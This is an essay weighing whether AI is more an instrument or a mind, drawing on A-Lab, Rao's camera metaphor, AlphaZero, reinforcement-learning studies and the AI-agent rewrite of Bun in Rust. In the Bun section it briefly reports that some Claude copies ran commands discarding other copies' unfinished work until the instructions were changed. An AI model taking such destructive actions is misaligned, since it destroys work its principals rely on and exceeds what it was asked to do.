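Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, think that science is increasingly limited mainly by thinking, because researchers can't read, compare and test ideas fast enough. Where physical experiments still limit progress, they expect AI to help by reconciling earlier results and designing the next experiment better, as the technician with the blood samples did. They report that Denario, a set of cooperating AI programs that some of them built, found the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity consistent. Because that is a mathematical problem, the result is a better test of the programs' reasoning than of the paper's claim about laboratories.

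Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Science* that AI systems which only read, reason and compute eventually stop making progress because nothing outside the computer corrects them. They don't measure when this happens. They say automated laboratories have the opposite weakness. Systems such as A-Lab, RoboChem and CRESt choose experiments, run them and use the results to choose the next ones. But when an experiment goes wrong, they adjust settings such as the temperature and don't check whether the hypothesis behind it was mistaken.

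Robots at A-Lab, in the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, supplied plenty of new observations, but chemists disagreed about what they meant. In 2023 A-Lab's developers reported that, in 17 days, the robots had made 41 of the 58 computer-predicted materials they attempted. Machine learning helped the robots identify each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern. Other chemists reexamined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that in many cases the software had mistaken a known compound, in which different atoms share the same positions at random, for a new one in which each kind of atom has its own positions. A-Lab's developers defended their work.

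## Is present-day AI closer to an instrument or to a mind?

A-Lab's software converted X-ray patterns into names of compounds. It could be seen as the last component of an X-ray machine or as a junior chemist who made mistakes. The same question applies to language models on a larger scale, and the answer affects whether people expect them only to show what is there to detect or also to work things out and pursue aims of their own.

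### A camera pointed at data

Rao (2023), in *A Camera, Not an Engine*, compares a large AI model to the James Webb Space Telescope. The telescope collects infrared light from existing galaxies, and software adds colors so that people can see the result. In Rao's account, the chips that train a model similarly reveal what is in collections of text and images too large for anyone to look through. His title reverses that of Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*, which argues that economic theories help to produce the behavior they seem to describe. Rao makes the opposite claim about generative AI, which he thinks people mistake for a machine that makes things when it mostly shows them what the data already contained.

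Rao's main reason is that such simple programs do so much. Early AI systems needed a lot of ingenious code and little data, whereas modern ones need an enormous amount of data and fairly little code, most of it for multiplying tables of numbers. He concludes that models are "only as smart as their training data", and that intelligence is a hidden property of data that training makes usable. He says even a model's size describes the data. A "7 billion parameter" model has 7 billion numbers that training adjusts, and he compares this to the length of a tape measure, which shows how large an object it can measure. He suggests applying the same method to records of sunspots or ocean currents.

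Data alone can't explain how well a program performs, because different methods get very different results from the same data. The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest, gave programs 1.2 million labeled pictures to learn from. A program failed on a new picture if the right label was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 the best of the older methods failed about 26% of the time, and a neural network called AlexNet about 16%. By 2015 a better network trained on the same pictures failed less than 4% of the time. Rao says only that the method stops mattering "beyond a point", so he could accept these results and still claim that data set the limit once methods are good. In 2023 he also wondered whether models were already close to that limit, which now looks premature, although developers have since added data as well as improved their methods.

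A model that finds patterns in records people already have is making inferences from a fixed body of information. For whoever owns the records, training it is more like compiling a statistical table than taking a photograph. But most users have read almost none of the data, so an answer about Sanskrit grammar or tax law can give them new information. The AI that Rao compares to a camera therefore extends intelligence for humanity as a whole and perception for many of its users.

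### The map inside the model

In a sequel, *A Camera, Not an Engine II*, Rao (2026) describes generative AI as an instrument for seeing in latent space, a model's internal map of its data. The model represents each word or picture as a list of numbers, like coordinates, and training puts similar things close together. Pasquinelli and Joler quote an example in which the list for "apartment" begins −0.2, 0.3, −4.2, 5.1 and the list for "house" begins −0.2, 0.3, −4.0, 5.1. On these four numbers, the two words are only 0.2 apart. The full lists contain hundreds of numbers or more. Rao compares writing a prompt to typing in the coordinates that steer a telescope.

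Unlike a camera, a model can depict things that nobody recorded, because its map has positions for them. It can describe a Tudor submarine, for example, because the map has a region between Tudor ships and submarines. This makes the model useful for inventing things, but producing clear pictures of objects that weren't there would be a fault in a camera.

Pasquinelli and Joler, who call machine learning a "nooscope", an instrument for looking at knowledge, give more weight to such faults. They point out how much a model has to leave out. The full ImageNet collection has 14 million pictures and takes up about 150 gigabytes. Inception v3, a Google program trained on it, takes up 92 megabytes, about 1,600 times less, and still labels 78% of pictures correctly. Some of what a model keeps is misleading. When a Google engineer ran a similar network backward to make it draw what it had learned,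 its dumbbells always had a human arm attached. Pasquinelli and Joler also mention software that added nonexistent tumors when converting one kind of medical image into another, because its training pictures contained a misleading proportion of tumors. Its users thought they were seeing the patient, but the image also reflected what the program had learned.

Rao treats the processing as little more than false color and thinks what matters comes from the input. Pasquinelli and Joler reply, in effect, that people made the input too. Workers paid a few cents a task labeled the ImageNet pictures, using categories that included "failure, loser". Their account is better at explaining why models make particular mistakes but worse at explaining their successes. They wrote in 2020 that machine learning automates the past and can only improvise within the limits of its training data. The mathematical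 results of 2026 show that this was too strong, at least for mathematics.

### Markets, libraries and ants

Other writers agree that AI is not a mind but compare it to institutions rather than lenses. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models let people use information that others have accumulated, as writing, print and libraries do. Models also reorganize that information, as markets do. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less, without needing to know about the mine. The price is a "lossy" summary, which leaves out too much detail for anyone to reconstruct the original. Similarly, someone who asks a model for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants without knowing who they were. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, calls language models "a new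 form of information retrieval".

This account explains why people start to behave differently when others rely on a summary of what they do. The camera comparison leaves this out, because photographing a galaxy doesn't change it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for the higher grade. If a grade required 60 pounds a bushel, say, equal amounts of 62-pound and 58-pound wheat would pass. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to write documents with a model's summary in mind, and people are already trying to influence training data.

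Farrell and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, which perceive and act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals. They think more data and computing power won't change this, though they allow that other kinds of AI might one day do these things. But being a social technology doesn't rule out intelligence, since a bureaucracy is a social technology made of intelligent people. One of the four, James Evans, later co-wrote the 2026 paper that predicts an intelligence explosion among people and AI agents.

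Every's *After automation*, a short essay by Albrecht, treats AI as something people need help to perceive, rather than as an instrument for perceiving other things. Albrecht thinks a model is more like an animal with different senses than a human mind that speaks English. Biologists call the part of the world that an animal can perceive its "umwelt". A desert ant finds its way home by counting its steps, for example, whereas a person looks for landmarks. If language conveys only part of what a model contains, people might do better with devices that turn the rest into touch, temperature or vibration. The feelSpace belt shows that people can learn to use such a signal. However, the belt conveys a single number, the direction of north, and Albrecht doesn't say which of the many numbers in a latent space would be worth feeling. The underlying idea, that people can learn something from a model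 that nobody has put into words, is easier to test, and researchers have tried it with chess.

### Microscope, muse, agent of understanding

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, drew on a literature review and stories from dozens of scientists to distinguish three roles for a computer, ranging from instrument to mind. As a microscope, it reveals things that experiments can't yet show. As a muse, it suggests ideas that people then develop. As an agent of understanding, it grasps something new by itself. The roles can overlap, but the machine does more of the thinking in each successive one.

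Krenn and colleagues borrow their definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this definition, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognize the theory's typical consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases knows without doing any arithmetic that heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside. A machine that always predicted correctly but could give no reasons would not supply this kind of understanding. Krenn and colleagues put AlphaFold in that class.

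The reading of the Herculaneum scrolls is a good recent example of AI used like a microscope. The eruption of Vesuvius turned the scrolls to charcoal in AD 79. They are too brittle to unroll, and in X-ray scans their carbon ink looks almost the same as the burnt papyrus. In 2023 Casey Handmer, an entrant in a prize contest, stared at the scans until he noticed a faint texture, like cracked mud, where there was ink. Luke Farritor, a student, trained a neural network to find more of it and revealed a Greek word for purple. By early 2024 he and two others had recovered more than 2,000 letters. The winning programs detected tiny spots of ink without using any information about the Greek alphabet, so they were much less likely to invent letters than the medical software was to invent tumors. The letters were already in the scans, so this was a gain in inference, although it gave scholars a text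 that nobody had read for nearly two thousand years.

As an example of AI as a muse, Krenn and colleagues describe a program that searched for new experiments in quantum physics. It found one that produced far more entanglement (a link between the states of separate particles) than anyone expected, and the physicists worked out why and used the principle elsewhere. In a more recent case, from 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, searched the latent space of AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, for concepts that chess players might not have. They looked for directions in that space that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a direction only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and a weaker version of the program could learn from positions illustrating it.

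Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the result suggests that experts can learn from a machine's internal map through examples, which gives Albrecht some support. The researchers found the concepts and chose the positions, however, so the result doesn't make AlphaZero a teacher.

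As of 2022, Krenn and colleagues had found no example of an agent of understanding. They proposed a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. Language models can now explain a good deal of established science this well, but they may be repeating what textbooks say. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are better candidates for understanding because no textbook contained them, but a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. To meet Krenn and colleagues' standard, the machine would have to use its idea in a new setting or explain it well enough for mathematicians to do so. It is too early to say whether this has happened with OpenAI's October manuscripts.

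### Learning without examples

AlphaZero is an awkward case for Rao because it learned without human games and still surpassed everyone who had ever played. It used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program receives scores for its choices and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely.

Developers now train language models in this way too, using problems whose answers a computer can check. Suppose a model trained only to imitate human text solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. In a thousand attempts it will succeed about ten times, and training on those ten can make success routine, even though nobody has shown it a solution. If its chance of success is zero, it will have no successes to learn from.

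The question is therefore whether trial-and-error training adds abilities or only brings out those the model had already learned from its data. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems, which supports Rao's view. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that much longer training let a model solve some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. Both studies used models that are small by 2026 standards, so neither settles the question for the largest ones.

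Rao has an answer for chess in what he calls "computational reality." His list of discoveries about it includes fractals such as the Mandelbrot set, which comes from repeating the formula z² + c. Nobody designed these shapes, and people needed computers to see them. AlphaZero could likewise be a camera pointed at chess. This answer keeps the comparison to a camera but gives up the claim about training data. If everything that follows from a set of rules counts as data, then every correct deduction counts as seeing, and no possible machine could be smarter than its data.

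### Translating half a million lines of code

An agent here means an AI system that acts over many steps and uses the results of each step to choose the next. In his 2026 essay, Rao argues that an agent can resemble either a camera or an engine, even though its ability to act makes it look more like an engine. It is like a camera when it observes more than it does, and so learns more than it needs for the next action, and like an engine when it does more than it observes. For example, an agent that changes one setting and then reads the whole error log is acting like a camera, while one that sends 10,000 emails and ignores the replies is acting like an engine.

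One of the best-documented long projects by AI agents is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically rejects many of the memory errors they kept having to fix. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating its 535,496 lines would have taken a small team a year. A pre-release Claude model did most of the work in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he is not a neutral source.

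Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, producing as many as 1,300 lines a minute. One copy translated each file, and two others checked the translation for faults. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies finished the translation after about two days, but none of it compiled, and fixing some 1,600 errors took roughly 12 more hours. The copies then worked through Bun's tests. In July, Willison (2026) inspected the installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his computer and found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release. This supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping the port.

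Neither a library catalog nor a telescope can do this, but Sumner directed much of the work. He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, and for most of the 11 days he read the output and had Claude change the procedure when something went wrong. Early on, some copies of Claude ran commands that set aside or discarded the others' unfinished work, until he had the instructions changed.

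Rao's best reply is that nothing about the task was hidden. The old program specified what the new one should do, and a million automatic checks that didn't depend on Zig or Rust showed whether it did. Rao calls such domains "highly playable". Chess players are surprised when they haven't calculated far enough, since no new pieces can appear on the board. Likewise, a failed test in the Bun project usually meant that Claude had made a mistake, not that it lacked some fact about the world. The same is true of much of the software research that Claude now leads at Anthropic. Rao expects agents to need far more feedback in domains where new elements do appear.

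The reply works if the question is whether agents can find out what nobody knows. It doesn't show that they are instruments, because mathematicians also reason well from given information, and nobody doubts that they have minds. The revised distinction is also hard to apply. The Bun project had two reviewers for every writer, which suggests camera mode, yet it produced about a million lines of new code in less than two weeks. Rao gives no common unit for comparing seeing with doing. A surgeon who checks every scan is in camera mode while a reckless one is in engine mode, so the distinction measures how carefully an agent uses feedback, whether or not it has a mind.

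Farrell and Shalizi raise a different doubt in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say language models don't reliably pursue a goal, and cite research in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned. Claude stayed on course for 11 days partly because Sumner had surrounded it with tests, reviewers and small, separate tasks, so it was less independent than the length of the run suggests. But human programmers also rely on tests and reviewers, so needing them is not good evidence of lacking a mind.

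### Seeing and thinking come apart

In *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, Sminchisescu (2026) argues that perception has had no breakthrough comparable to the one in language. Training on text gave language models a wide range of abilities, including translation, programming and some kinds of reasoning, without a separate system for each. Programs can label objects, estimate distances or caption a video, but most new perceptual tasks still need their own training. If AI models were cameras in the ordinary sense, perception should be their strength. Many people thought it was in 2020, when Pasquinelli and Joler cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that AI systems were sophisticated at perception rather than cognition.

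Part of the difficulty is the variety of things to see. COCO, a widely used collection of training pictures, has 80 categories of object, and LVIS, a larger one, has 1,203, while biologists have described about a million species of insect alone. Naming an object is also only part of the task, since a program that recognizes a door may not know whether it swings or slides, or whether something is blocking it.

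Tracking things over time is harder. Suppose a video shows someone hiding a coin under one of two identical cups, then swapping the cups behind a screen with only their hands visible above it. No single frame shows where the coin ends up, so a viewer has to keep track of objects that are out of sight. Sminchisescu wants systems to maintain such a record, revise it when new evidence arrives, and report when they are uncertain. A fluent description of the video is poor evidence that a system has done this, because the system may be describing what usually happens in such videos. Processing a longer video isn't enough either, since the system also has to remember the cups when they reappear the next day.

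This position paper relies mostly on argument rather than measurement. Sminchisescu, who works at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, also recommends an approach he helped develop. He acknowledges that leading models already handle images, sound and video, and that companies may have made more progress than they have disclosed. The gap may therefore be smaller than he thinks, and it could close quickly.

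Even a temporary gap shows that sensing and general cognition can exist separately in machines. A webcam senses without thinking. AlphaZero receives the position of every piece as exact data, so it doesn't need vision, and neither did the models that wrote new proofs in 2026. People learn to see long before they learn algebra, which may be why Hooke expected better eyes to come first and Leibniz had to argue for better reasoning. AI developers have made a lot of progress in the opposite order, partly because people had already written down so much of what they saw.
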